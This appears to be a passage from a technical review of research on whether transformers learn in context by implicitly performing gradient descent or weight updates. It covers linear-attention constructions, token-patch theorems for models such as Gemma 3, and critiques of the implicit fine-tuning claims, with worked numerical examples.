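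The researchers then gave both layers larger inputs or larger targets than in training, and both got worse in the same way. Matching errors are better evidence that the layers work alike than matching success, since any good method would succeed on familiar problems. The researchers also applied each layer many times in a row, although the trained one had been trained for only a single application. Both quickly diverged, but when the researchers multiplied every update by 0.75, both steadily reduced the loss over 50 steps.

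Deeper models did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant that they call GD++, which also transforms the inputs between steps:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma XX^T)\,x_j,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the demonstration inputs. If inputs vary much more in one direction than in another, a step that is small enough for the first direction is very slow in the second. The transformation evens them out. For a two-layer model that uses the same weights twice, GD++ fits almost perfectly with just one extra number, $\gamma$. For five layers with separate weights, it needs a step size and a $\gamma$ for each layer, and averaging the trained and hand-built weights no longer preserves the loss. The predictions still match closely, but a description with ten adjustable numbers is easier to fit than one with a single step size.

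### Separate tokens and curved functions

The hand-built layer assumes that each $x$ and its $y$ arrive in the same token, but in most prompts they come one after the other. When von Oswald and colleagues separated them, a trained two-layer model matched one gradient step, not two, and took about ten times as long to train. The first layer seems to copy each $y$ into the token of its $x$, which leaves only the second layer to take a step. Just before the loss fell, the first layer's output at each token became highly sensitive to the neighbouring token. Von Oswald and colleagues could not train the model to do this with linear attention alone, so they had to put softmax back into the first layer.

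Nor is the method limited to straight lines. An MLP layer can first turn each input $x$ into a list of features $m(x)$, after which attention takes a gradient step on a linear model of those features. If $f$ is the current prediction function, the step is

$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = f(x) + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr)\,k(x_i,x), \qquad k(x_i,x) = m(x_i)^Tm(x).$$

The function $k$ measures how similar two inputs are. The formula no longer contains any weights. It describes functional gradient descent, which adjusts the predictions for all inputs at once, most strongly for those that resemble a badly predicted demonstration. On sine waves with ten demonstrations each, a trained block with an MLP layer and attention produced nearly the same curves as an MLP whose output layer received a real gradient step.

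von Oswald and colleagues conclude that trained transformers become mesa-optimizers, a term from AI safety research for trained models that themselves run an optimisation. They expected this to explain only part of what happens in larger models, and whether language models do the same is a separate dispute.

### The best possible single layer

In the one-layer experiments, training found gradient descent. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that it could not have found anything better. They considered a linear attention layer trained on random regression problems with normally distributed inputs, and showed that the lowest possible training loss belongs to a layer that takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent. "Preconditioned" means that the step size can differ between directions.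 If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the inputs in direction $i$, and the prompt contains $n$ demonstrations, the best step size in that direction is

$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k}.$$

With many demonstrations, the step size is close to $1/\lambda_i$, so a direction with a hundred times the variance gets a step size about a hundredth as large. With few demonstrations, the sum in the denominator makes every step smaller, which helps prevent overfitting.

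If all $d$ directions have variance 1, the formula gives a step size of $n/(n+d+1)$ for each. For one dimension and two demonstrations, this is 0.5. On the demonstrations $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, a step of this size would take $w$ from 0 to 2.5, past the correct value of 2. The step size is the best compromise over all the problems in the training distribution. The layer can't adjust it to a particular prompt, because the learning procedure is stored in the weights and the prompt only supplies the data.

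The results for deeper models are weaker. Ahn and colleagues identified weight settings at which $L$ layers perform $L$ preconditioned steps and the gradient of the training loss is zero. One of these settings corresponds to GD++ when the inputs vary equally in all directions. They didn't prove that these settings are the best or that training reaches them. But in their experiments, a three-layer model had the predicted structure, and the loss at these settings was close to zero.

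### Least squares and ridge regression

Linear attention layers do little besides multiply and add, so it isn't very surprising that the best one takes a gradient step. In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained full transformers, with softmax, MLP layers and layer normalisation, and checked which textbook method best matched each model's predictions.

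Three of these methods are easy to compare on $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$. All of them use the sum of $x_iy_i$, which is 10. One gradient step, as above, multiplies it by 0.05 and gets $w = 0.5$. Least squares divides it by the sum of the squared inputs, which is 5, and gets the exact answer, $w = 2$. Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda w^2$ for large weights, so it divides by $5 + \lambda$ and gets $w = 1.67$ when $\lambda = 1$. The penalty makes the answer worse here, but it helps when the targets contain random errors.

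On eight-dimensional problems without noise, the best model had 16 layers and made almost the same predictions as least squares, with a normalised squared difference below 0.01 for almost any number of demonstrations. Even with fewer than eight demonstrations, when many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, its predictions agreed with those of the shortest such vector, which is the one least squares gives.

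When Akyürek and colleagues added noise to the targets, ridge regression became the better description of the model. In theory, the best penalty for such data is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the true weights. This penalty also fitted the model best for every combination of the two variances they tested.

The algorithm a model most resembled also depended on its depth. On noiseless problems, one-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and models with eight or more were closest to least squares. But even the gradient step described the one-layer models poorly.

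Gradient descent could fit all three descriptions. If it starts from zero and runs for long enough with a suitable step size, it reaches the least-squares solution, and when there are several, it reaches the shortest one. If it stops early, its answer is often similar to that of ridge regression. A deeper model could therefore move from one description to the next by taking more steps, so comparing outputs can't show whether the mechanism has changed.

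Akyürek and colleagues studied the model's internal computation with probes, which are small networks trained to predict a quantity from another model's hidden states. In four-dimensional problems, their probes recovered the sum of $x_iy_i$ from about layer 7 and the least-squares weights from about layer 12. All three methods use the sum, so finding it doesn't help identify which one the model uses.

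The weights are more interesting, because no token contains them in the hand-built layers. But a probe with an extra layer recovered them better than a linear one, so the model must encode them in a more complicated way than as a plain list of numbers, and a flexible probe may do part of the computation itself. The researchers partly addressed this with a control model for problems whose weights were always the same. The probes recovered the sum much less well from that model. Still, a probe shows only that the information is present. To show that the model uses it, researchers would have to change the encoded weights and see whether the predictions change accordingly.

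### How softmax breaks the single matrix

With linear attention, the demonstrations act on every query through the same matrix $\Delta W$. This remains true for a stack of such layers, as long as the demonstrations do not attend to the query. It does not hold for softmax attention, because the attention weights depend nonlinearly on the query.

With the same two demonstrations, softmax attention instead turns the scores into shares of the targets 2 and 4. For query 3, the scores 3 and 6 become shares of 0.05 and 0.95, and the output is about 3.9. For query 5, the output is about 4.0. A single weight $w$ would have to be 1.3 for query 3 and 0.8 for query 5. For query 0, both scores are zero, so the output is 3, and no weight turns 0 into 3. For most individual queries, one can still describe the effect of the demonstrations as a weight change, but the change differs between queries, so softmax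 attention fails the single-state test.

von Oswald and colleagues found that a layer with one softmax head could not match a gradient step, while a layer with two came much closer. For a small score $s$, softmax works with $e^s \approx 1 + s$. Linear attention needs the $s$, and the 1 adds an unwanted constant. A second head can cancel that constant by subtraction, and the trained weights showed roughly this pattern. The repair is only approximate, and the agreement with gradient descent remained worse than with linear attention.

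### Steps written out as tokens

If each layer takes one gradient step, a one-layer model can take only one step per pass. Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, let such a model write intermediate results before it answers, as language models do when they reason in words. The model's task is to output the hidden weight vector itself. It writes a first estimate $w_1$ as a new token, uses that estimate and the demonstrations to write $w_2$, and so on.

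Their layer uses linear attention, but it arranges the computation differently from the layer by von Oswald and colleagues. The query vector comes from the latest estimate $w$, the score for each demonstration is its error $x_i^Tw - y_i$, and the value is $x_i$ times the negative step size. If the latest estimate in the running example is 0.5, the scores are $-1.5$ and $-3$. The layer then adds $0.05 \times (1.5\cdot 1 + 3\cdot 2) = 0.375$ to the estimate and writes the result, 0.875, explicitly, whereas the two hand-built layers only implied it.

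Huang and colleagues proved that the best such layer takes a single gradient step if it writes no intermediate steps, and can take one gradient step for each step it writes. The number of steps needed for a nearly exact answer grows only with the logarithm of the dimension, provided that there are somewhat more demonstrations than dimensions. Their experiments used ten dimensions and 20 demonstrations. By their formula, the lowest possible loss for one step in that setting is about 1.8, compared with 5 for always guessing zero. The loss came close to zero with ten written steps and fell further with up to 40.

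Unlike in the earlier experiments, Huang and colleagues trained the model on the successive results of real gradient descent, so it is less surprising that it learned to continue them. Their proof that training succeeds assumes a special starting point with most of the weights at zero, although in the experiments training also succeeded from random weights. The learned step carried over to inputs with a different distribution.

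In this model, the updated weights exist as a separate item in the context. The layer uses the latest estimate of them to produce the next one. This resembles Achilles adding lines to his notebook, except that the layer's stored matrices also carry out the step.

### Logistic regression with softmax

The trouble with softmax partly comes from the choice of squared error as the loss. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, turned to classification, where each $y_i$ is either 1 or $-1$ and the sign of $\theta^Tx$ is the prediction. Let $z_i = y_ix_i$, so that $\theta^Tz_i$ is positive when the weight vector $\theta$ classifies demonstration $i$ correctly. They used the exponential loss, a close relative of the usual loss for logistic regression:

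$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-\theta^Tz_i}, \qquad -\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{L(\theta)} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e^{-\theta^Tz_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta^Tz_j}}\,z_i.$$

The fractions are the softmax of the scores $-\theta^Tz_i$. A single softmax head with the $z_i$ as values therefore outputs the negative gradient divided by the loss, and adding this output to $\theta$ is a step of normalised gradient descent. For example, with $z_1 = (1,0)$, $z_2 = (0,1)$ and $\theta = (2,0)$, the scores are $-2$ and $0$, and the fractions are 0.12 and 0.88. Most of the update comes from the second demonstration, which $\theta$ doesn't yet classify either way.

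An earlier construction by Bai and colleagues also covered logistic regression, along with ridge regression and several other methods. But as Zhang and Cao describe it, that construction replaces softmax with a simpler function and only approximates gradient descent. The number of heads it needs grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the target error, whereas the softmax version needs one head per layer and has no error.

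Zhang and Cao also trained a single layer to imitate one step of ordinary gradient descent, and proved that it learns the normalised version instead. They take this as a sign that transformers may discover algorithms that differ from the ones they are taught. A more modest explanation is that softmax shares always add up to 1, so this layer cannot reproduce the ordinary step exactly. The loss on the training problems is also nearly constant when there are many demonstrations, so dividing the step by it changes little more than the step size, and training can compensate for that.

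The difference shows when the trained layer runs repeatedly, because the normalised steps don't shrink as the loss falls. On problems with 500 demonstrations and input distributions not used in training, the repeated layer stayed very close to normalised gradient descent and did better than ordinary gradient descent. The proof covers a layer trained once and then repeated. The researchers also trained a model with 20 repetitions as a whole, and it developed the predicted structure, but they have no proof for that case.

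The vector $\theta$ has its own token and is fully computed before any query appears, so one state can serve every query even though the layers use softmax. The construction only produces $\theta$, so a further operation must multiply it with the query to get a prediction. In that multiplication, $\theta$ acts as a stored weight would, although it is a hidden state the model computed from the prompt.

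## Theorems that rewrite any prompt as a weight change

The exact results about gradient steps all rely on a special case, such as linear attention, a prompt made of demonstrations, or hand-chosen weights. The theorem by Dherin and colleagues holds for softmax attention, almost any weights, and any prompt, including a rule stated in words.

It gets this generality by putting the weight change in a different part of the block. Von Oswald and colleagues found the weight change inside the attention layer, whereas Dherin and colleagues leave attention alone and work out how the MLP layer after it would have to change to make up for a missing prompt. Innocenti (2025), in *In-Context Learning Demystified?*, called the derivation "remarkably simple", and it takes only one outer product.

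### The smallest change that replaces a prompt

Suppose the prompt is "Map a country to its capital. Egypt:" and we want to delete the rule, leaving "Egypt:". Let $a_C$ be the vector that enters the MLP layer at the last token when the full prompt $C$ is present, and $a$ the vector that enters it when the rule is missing. The MLP layer starts by multiplying this vector by its first matrix, $W_1$. We want a change $\Delta W$ that gives the same product without the rule as with it:

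$$(W_1+\Delta W)\,a = W_1a_C, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta W\,a = W_1(a_C-a).$$

The solution that Dherin and colleagues give is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W_1(a_C-a)\,a^T}{\|a\|^2}.$$

Here $a_C-a$ is how much the rule changes the output of attention, and $W_1(a_C-a)$ is that change multiplied by the first matrix. The row vector $a^T$ has the same entries as $a$, and $\|a\|^2$ is the sum of their squares. Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $a$ produces $a^Ta$ in the numerator, which cancels $\|a\|^2$ and leaves the required $W_1(a_C-a)$. The formula works unless every entry of $a$ is zero.

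Once the first products agree, everything the MLP layer computes from them agrees too, however complicated the rest of the layer is. Dherin and colleagues call $\Delta W$ a token patch because it is exact for only one token.

Many other matrices would also work. We can add any matrix $M$ with $Ma=0$ to $\Delta W$, and the sum still has the right effect on $a$. But every row of $\Delta W$ is a multiple of $a^T$, while every row of $M$ is at right angles to $a$. If we measure the size of a matrix by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, Pythagoras' theorem gives

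$$\|\Delta W+M\|^2 = \|\Delta W\|^2+\|M\|^2.$$

Any addition therefore makes the change larger, so the token patch is the smallest change that works. It also has no effect on vectors at right angles to $a$.

### A patch for a two-by-two matrix

Take the matrix

$$W_1=\begin{bmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{bmatrix},$$

and suppose that attention outputs $(1,0)$ without the prompt and $(1,2)$ with it. The difference is $(0,2)$, which $W_1$ turns into $(0,2)$. Since $\|a\|^2=1$, the patch is

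$$\Delta W=\begin{bmatrix}0\\2\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1&0\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

With the prompt, the original matrix turns $(1,2)$ into $(2,3)$. Without it, the patched matrix turns $(1,0)$ into $(2,3)$ as well.

Now take a second query, for which attention outputs $(0,1)$ without the prompt. This vector is at right angles to the first, so the patch does nothing to it. If the prompt would have changed this output too, we need a new patch.

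In this example, a single matrix serves both queries. Suppose the prompt adds $(0,2)$ to the attention output of every query. The table compares the patch from the first query with a larger change that has 2 in both bottom entries.

| Attention output without the prompt | Result with the prompt | Result with the first query's patch | Result with the larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 3) | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |
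| (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |
| (1, 1) | (2, 4) | (2, 4) | (2, 6) |

The larger change is right for both of the original queries but wrong for a third. No matrix can be right for all three, because what it adds for $(1,1)$ must be the sum of what it adds for the other two. Adding $(0,2)$ to the bias $b_1$ would work for every query in this example, but only because I made the prompt's contribution the same each time. In real attention, the prompt's contribution usually changes with the query.

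### Residual connections and deeper models

In a real transformer block, the vector that enters the MLP layer also bypasses it through the residual connection. Changing $W_1$ doesn't affect that route, so the block would still add $a$ where it should add $a_C$. Dherin and colleagues correct this by adding $a_C-a$ to the final bias $b_2$, so this part of the weight change is just a copy of the prompt's contribution to the hidden state.

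For a model with many blocks, they first patch the first block so that it outputs the hidden state that the full prompt would have produced. The second block then receives the correct input, so the same argument applies to it and to each later block in turn. Each patch after the first therefore starts from a hidden state that the prompt has already influenced.

They checked this on a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, with 100 demonstrations per prompt and two-dimensional inputs. Over 100 test tasks, the blocks' outputs with the prompt matched their outputs with the patches to about one part in a million. The algebra guarantees exact agreement, so this tested rounding errors more than the theory.

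Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the first version of the theorem to later blocks, to the usual placement of layer normalisation, and to every token position. They confirmed the equality on a 5-layer regression model. The extension to every position patches a block that receives only the query token so that it outputs what the original block produces at any other position in the prompt. In the capitals prompt, a suitable patch would make a block that receives only the final colon output the hidden state of "Tokyo". The patch has to make up for both the missing context and the difference between the two tokens, so it can evidently contain much more than a rule.

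Innocenti and Achour also measured how closely the patches for different positions align. They flattened each patch into a vector and took the cosine of the angle between pairs of vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The pattern of alignment between positions looked similar in every block, whereas the last token's patches showed no consistent pattern from block to block. Within a block, however, all these patches share the same right-hand vector, so the cosine depends only on their left-hand vectors. It therefore compares how the hidden states differ from the query's after multiplication by $W_1$, which can be measured without referring to a weight change.

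### Exact patches for Gemma and Falcon

Many current models have no biases, and so no obvious place to put $a_C-a$. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google.

A Gemma block has two input matrices in its MLP layer, and each gets a rank-one change of the same form as before. The block also normalises the MLP's output and multiplies each entry by a trained number. These numbers form a vector $m$. If $f$ is the normalised output, the block adds $m_if_i$ to entry $i$ of the hidden state, so the missing difference can go into $m$:

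$$\Delta m_i=\frac{(a_C-a)_i}{f_i}.$$

This requires every $f_i$ to be nonzero, and an $f_i$ close to zero can make the change to $m_i$ very large. If $f_i$ is 0.001 and the missing difference is 0.5, then $m_i$ must change by 500. Goldwaser and colleagues therefore also developed a more stable version, which puts most of the difference into the MLP's output matrix and leaves only a small remainder for $m$.

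They tested the patches on prompts such as a request for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. For each new token, the procedure was as follows:

1. Run the original model on the full prompt and everything generated so far, and record the output of each block.
2. Run the model again with only the latest token. At each block, compute a patch that makes the output match the recorded one, apply it, and pass the result to the next block.
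3. Compare the two models' predictions for the next token.

If the predictions differed, both models continued with the original model's token, so that one mismatch wouldn't spoil the rest of the comparison.

With numbers stored in 32 bits, the patched Gemma 3 always predicted the same token as the original. With a less precise 16-bit format, the basic patches agreed on 87.5% of tokens and the stable ones on all of them. The patches also worked when the context included an image. Falcon-7B, which lacks Gemma's second normalisation step, matched on every token even with the basic patches in 16 bits.

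One prompt was an instruction to write exactly 20 words on the meaning of life without the letter "e". Neither Gemma nor the patched model followed the constraint. The patch reproduces the prompt's effect on the model, including any failure to follow instructions.

These tests are useful for engineering because they show that the formulas still work despite rounding errors in models with billions of weights. But they aren't evidence that Gemma learns from its prompt by changing weights. The second step forces each block to output a vector recorded in the first step, so we'd expect agreement whatever process produced that vector.

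### Which weights have to change

Goldwaser and colleagues generalise the result to any block that meets two conditions. The first is "input controllability", meaning that some change to the block's inner weights can make up for a changed input. The second is "output controllability", meaning that some change to its outer weights can add any required vector to the output. If the activations are nonzero, a block that meets both conditions has an exact patch. The blocks in Llama, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-2 meet them, as do those in models that divide the MLP layer among several "experts".

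The theorems also cover GPT-J, where attention and the MLP layer run in parallel, so the MLP layer in a block doesn't receive that block's attention output. An exact patch still exists because one can change the MLP's output weights to add whatever attention would have added. The patch then represents the prompt's effect as a change to the block's MLP layer, which had no role in producing that effect.

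Even within one architecture, the location of the weight change is largely a matter of choice. Goldwaser and colleagues point out that infinitely many updates give the same output. They prefer rank-one changes spread over all the layers, partly because these are small and easier to study. Patching only the last layer would be enough in theory, but it caused numerical problems. Patching the last few layers worked well. So we can't use the patches to determine in which layer the model stores or applies a rule.

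But the theorem can fail if a block normalises its MLP output and then uses fixed numbers in place of the trainable $m$. If the output has $d$ entries and the largest fixed number has absolute value $m_{\max}$, the output's length is at most $\sqrt d\,m_{\max}$. A patch can therefore change the output by at most $2\sqrt d\,m_{\max}$, and the missing attention output may be longer. For example, with two entries and both fixed numbers equal to 1, the limit is about 2.8, so no patch could replace an attention contribution of length 3.

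Goldwaser and colleagues say that no real-world architecture has this problem. One that did would lack only an adjustable weight in the right place for the rewriting. Its attention layers could still bring in information from the prompt, and as far as I can see, it could still learn in context.

### A gradient without an error

Dherin and colleagues also describe the patch as the result of gradient descent. They add the context one token at a time, keeping the query the same. Let $a_i$ be the attention output after $i$ tokens of context, with $a_0=a$. The next token changes the patch by

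$$\frac{W_1(a_{i+1}-a_i)\,a^T}{\|a\|^2}.$$

This equals one gradient step with learning rate $1/\|a\|^2$ on the loss

$$L_i(W)=\operatorname{trace}(\Delta_i^TW), \qquad \Delta_i=W_1(a_i-a_{i+1})\,a^T.$$

The trace expression multiplies matching entries of $\Delta_i$ and $W$ and adds the products. Its gradient is $\Delta_i$, whatever the value of $W$.

In the two-by-two example, suppose the first context token moves the attention output from $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$ and the second moves it to $(1,2)$. For both steps, the loss is minus the bottom-left entry of $W$. Each step therefore raises this entry by 1, which gives the total change of 2 we found before.

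If the second token had moved the attention output to $(1,-5)$ instead, the loss for that step would be plus 6 times the same entry, and "learning" would mean lowering that entry by 6. The loss has no target and no minimum. We can write down a loss that falls in whichever direction attention moves.

We could do this for any sequence of matrices by calling the difference between each matrix and the next a negative gradient. The trace loss therefore gives no independent standard for judging the updates. In the regression experiments by von Oswald and colleagues, the loss was the squared error on the demonstrations, which a gradient step could fail to reduce.

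Goldwaser and colleagues derive a similar form for modern blocks, where the problem is easier to see. Their steps for the MLP's output matrix use its activations under the full prompt, even in the first step, which is supposed to reflect only one token of context. The steps add up to the right patch, which is what the derivation needs to establish, but a real learner would have to read the whole prompt before taking the first one.

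### Random weights and meaningless prompts

The proof does not depend on the model being trained. We can still compute $a$ and $a_C$ and write down an exact patch if the weights have their random starting values, the prompt is a string of meaningless characters, or the demonstrations have wrong answers. We could even do this without a prompt, by adding random noise to $a$, calling the result $a_C$, and finding a patch for the noise.

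So the existence of a patch can't by itself explain why models learn from prompts. Innocenti gives the example of asking ChatGPT, "if 2+3 = 10 and 4+2 = 12, what is 2+8?" It answered 20, having worked out that it should double each sum. The theorem implies that a patched model could answer 20 without seeing the two demonstrations, and that if the model had missed the pattern and answered 10, another patch would reproduce that answer. The two cases differ in how the model arrived at $a_C$, which the theorem takes as given.

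To calculate the patch, we need $a_C$, which we get by running the model on the prompt we wanted to remove. Because the patch is calculated from that run, it reproduces the output whether the rule works like a weight or stays a premise, so we can't use it to decide which. This is true even if the model can report or reverse its rule, because each such request has its own patch.

Neither group claims that the model carries out the update, and Goldwaser and colleagues state that an exact rewriting doesn't imply that the transformer executes such a learning algorithm. The objection that the equivalence is trivial is therefore right that an equivalent weight change always exists, but the patches of trained models could still have some interesting structure.

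### What the structure of the patches adds

Dherin and colleagues argue that they do. Their main evidence is a comparison with explicit fine-tuning in a one-layer regression model. They gave the model a growing number of demonstrations and computed the patch for a query at each stage. Separately, they fine-tuned the MLP matrix on the same demonstrations, one at a time, with a learning rate tuned for the task. Test loss fell similarly with both methods, and the implicit and explicit weight changes pointed in similar directions.

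The loss curves add little. The patched model gives exactly the same output as the prompted one, so its curve is the model's ordinary in-context learning curve, and we already knew that both demonstrations and fine-tuning can reduce errors on regression. The similar directions are more interesting, because the theorem doesn't require them. We wouldn't expect a patch for meaningless text to resemble a training step. But this is one small model with two-dimensional inputs, and I wouldn't assume the result carries over to language models. On artificial grammars, Ghosh and colleagues found clear differences between learning from a prompt and fine-tuning.

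The other comparison replaced attention with a recurrent layer, which reads tokens in order and keeps a running state. With attention, each new demonstration changed the patch less than the one before, and the changes approached zero, but with the recurrent layer the changes stayed unstable. Dherin and colleagues suggest that this explains why standard recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning.

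It's worth working out what this experiment measured. The size of the change from one patch to the next is

$$\frac{\|W_1(a_{i+1}-a_i)\|}{\|a\|}.$$

With a fixed query, $\|a\|$ stays the same, so the patch stabilizes exactly when the attention output multiplied by $W_1$ does. Softmax attention outputs a weighted average of values. If its attention weights are spread fairly evenly over 100 demonstrations, one more can't change the average much, whether or not the model has learned anything useful. The two architectures do behave differently in the experiment, and stability may well help with learning. But the evidence is about how attention combines its inputs, and describing this as a weight update doesn't add much.

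Dherin and colleagues also hope to connect their theorem to model editing, where researchers insert a new fact by making a rank-one change to an MLP matrix. A token patch has the same form, but it only has to give the right output for one vector, while a useful edit has to work for many ways of asking about the fact.

### A new patch for every token

The token patch passes the removal test rather trivially, because the experimenter has kept the prompt's contribution for this same query. In a model of GPT-3's size, $W_1$ has about 604 million entries, but all the prompt information in a patch to $W_1$ comes from $a_C-a$, a list of 12,288 numbers. In the later layers, that difference may already encode "Cairo", so the patch could contain the answer but no rule.

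It fails the single-state test. Innocenti writes the theorem loosely as

$$f_\theta(C,x)=f_{\theta+\Delta\theta(C)}(x),$$

where $x$ is the query token, and warns that the notation isn't quite accurate. Written this way, the update seems to depend only on the context. It actually depends on $x$ as well, so a more careful version would have $\Delta\theta(C,x)$. That small addition removes the main similarity to fine-tuning, where the data determine the new weights before any query arrives. In Gemma's case, the patch changes even within a single answer, because each generated token needs its own. Goldwaser and colleagues accept this and describe in-context learning as a process in which the model reconfigures itself for each prediction.

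The convergence result doesn't help with the single-state test, because it lengthens the prompt for a fixed query, while the test varies the query for a fixed prompt. A patch for "Egypt" could converge after enough demonstrations and still be useless for "Peru".

But the failure of the token patch doesn't prove that no single change exists. The smallest patch for one query is a poor candidate, because it leaves every vector at right angles to $a$ untouched. A change that captured a general rule would often have to be larger. For one matrix to serve every query exactly, it would have to satisfy

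$$\Delta W\,a = W_1(a_C-a)$$

for all the pairs of $a$ and $a_C$ that the queries produce. In other words, the prompt's contribution, as seen through $W_1$, would have to be a linear function of $a$. Nothing in softmax attention guarantees this.

Finding a matrix that works for a few queries isn't enough either, because one always exists if their vectors $a$ are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. At GPT-3's size, that could be true of up to 12,288 queries, even if the prompt were meaningless. Dherin and colleagues also fit a single approximate change, called a thought patch, to many queries together. The informative test of such a patch is how well it works on queries that weren't used to fit it.

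## Pretrained language models: gradient descent or selection of a known task

A token patch exists for any transformer, even one that learns nothing from its prompt, and the models found to take gradient steps were small and trained on regression problems. So we still don't know what happens when a model pretrained on ordinary text reads "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, Egypt:". It may in effect fine-tune itself on the demonstrations, or it may have learned the task during pretraining, with the demonstrations only indicating which task to do.

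### Implicit fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues argued for the first account, using GPT models that nobody had trained specially for in-context learning. They start from the attention formula and leave out the softmax. The output for the last token, whose query vector is $q$, then splits into a sum over the query's own tokens and a sum over the demonstrations' tokens:

$$\Big(\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{query}} v_jk_j^T\Big)\,q \;+\; \Big(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{demonstrations}} v_ik_i^T\Big)\,q.$$

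They treat the first bracket as initial weights and the second as an update to them. In training, each example adds an outer product of error and input to the weights, so by analogy they call the values $v_i$ "meta-gradients".

But $v_i$ is a hidden state multiplied by a stored matrix, and nothing in the formula compares a prediction with a target. The formula also doesn't determine which bracket is the update, because matrices can be added in either order. In *Brewing Knowledge in Context*, Li, Liu and Li (2025) swap the brackets' roles in a version for softmax attention, so that the demonstrations supply the initial weights and the earlier query tokens supply the gradient.

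Dai and colleagues tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on six text classification datasets, using up to 32 demonstrations. They also fine-tuned the models' key and value matrices on the same demonstrations, taking one step per demonstration in prompt order. They then measured how similar the prompted and fine-tuned models were.

| Measure, averaged over datasets | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion | Baseline |
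|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the examples corrected by fine-tuning that the prompt also corrected | 85.6% | 89.4% | none |
| Cosine between the changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random changes |
| Cosine between attention scores within the query | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the demonstrations | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 for random attention |

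The high score on the first measure partly reflects the prompted model's accuracy. On SST-2, a sentiment dataset, the smaller model with a prompt was right on 92.7% of all examples, so it would get most of the fine-tuned model's correct examples right whatever the mechanism. The fine-tuned model was right on only 73.9%, compared with 70.5% for the model with neither demonstrations nor fine-tuning. The same demonstrations added 22 percentage points as a prompt and 3 as training data. This comparison somewhat favours the prompt, because Dai and colleagues chose the set of demonstrations that worked best as a prompt. Still, if the prompt did the same thing as this fine-tuning, it shouldn't improve accuracy so much more.

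They also used the analogy to design an attention layer with momentum, a common addition to gradient descent that carries over part of the earlier steps. The layer raised average accuracy on six tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%, but it also gives extra weight to recent tokens, which is known to help language models anyway.

### The same scores without training

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, reran the comparison on the smaller model and found problems with the measures. Dai and colleagues had scaled every attention output to the same length before computing how it changed, which can make unrelated changes look similar.

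Let $z$ be the output without demonstrations. Suppose that prompting adds a random vector $r$ to it, and fine-tuning adds another random vector $r'$, both $\sqrt3$ times as long as $z$. In a space with many dimensions, the three vectors will be almost at right angles to one another, so both new outputs are about twice as long as $z$. After scaling, the two changes are

$$\frac{z+r}{2\|z\|}-\frac{z}{\|z\|}=\frac{r-z}{2\|z\|} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{r'-z}{2\|z\|}.$$

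Both contain $-z$, so their cosine is 1/4 even though $r$ and $r'$ are unrelated. This is higher than either average in the table. Without the scaling, the smaller model's average fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

The measure for attention scores has a different flaw. It compares the scores themselves, which may agree simply because neither method moved them far. Deutch and colleagues compared the changes instead. They also added a baseline that the original study lacked, a model with random weights. Such a model can't learn in context, so any similarity it shows must have another source. These are the averages over the five datasets for which they report all three versions:

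| Corrected measure | Trained model | Random weights, trained embeddings | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in attention output | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Change in attention scores | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Deutch and colleagues conclude that untrained models score at least as well as trained ones. This is true of the attention outputs, but the trained model does modestly better on attention scores. Most of the similarity probably arises because both methods pass the same demonstrations through the same architecture.

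They also point out that information flows between layers differently in the two processes. In a forward pass, layer 5 receives information only from layers 1 to 4. In ordinary gradient descent, the loss is computed at the end of the network, so the update to layer 5 depends on every later layer too.

To remove this difference, they designed a layer-causal variant, in which each layer predicts the next token itself and learns only from its own error. The variant raised the average similarity from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for attention scores. These similarities are still low, and the variant also makes larger updates, which may account for part of the gain.

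Deutch and colleagues use the term "strong" correspondence for the claim that a prompt mimics fine-tuning of the model itself. The success of the regression experiments lends little support to this claim, because the gradient in those experiments was that of a small linear function the transformer was modelling, which is simple enough for one layer to compute.

### What transformers can do and what pretraining produces

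Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish two hypotheses that they think other researchers have conflated. The first is that, for a given task, there are some weights with which a transformer performs gradient descent on its demonstrations. The second is that any weights produced by ordinary pretraining do this for any well-defined task. Hand-built layers and models trained only on regression support the first hypothesis, but the first doesn't imply the second.

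They also say what equivalence would require. Let $M_\theta$ be the pretrained model and $D$ the demonstrations. A learning algorithm that turns $\theta$ into $\theta_D$ is equivalent to in-context learning if

$$M_\theta(D,x)=M_{\theta_D}(x)\quad\text{for every query } x.$$

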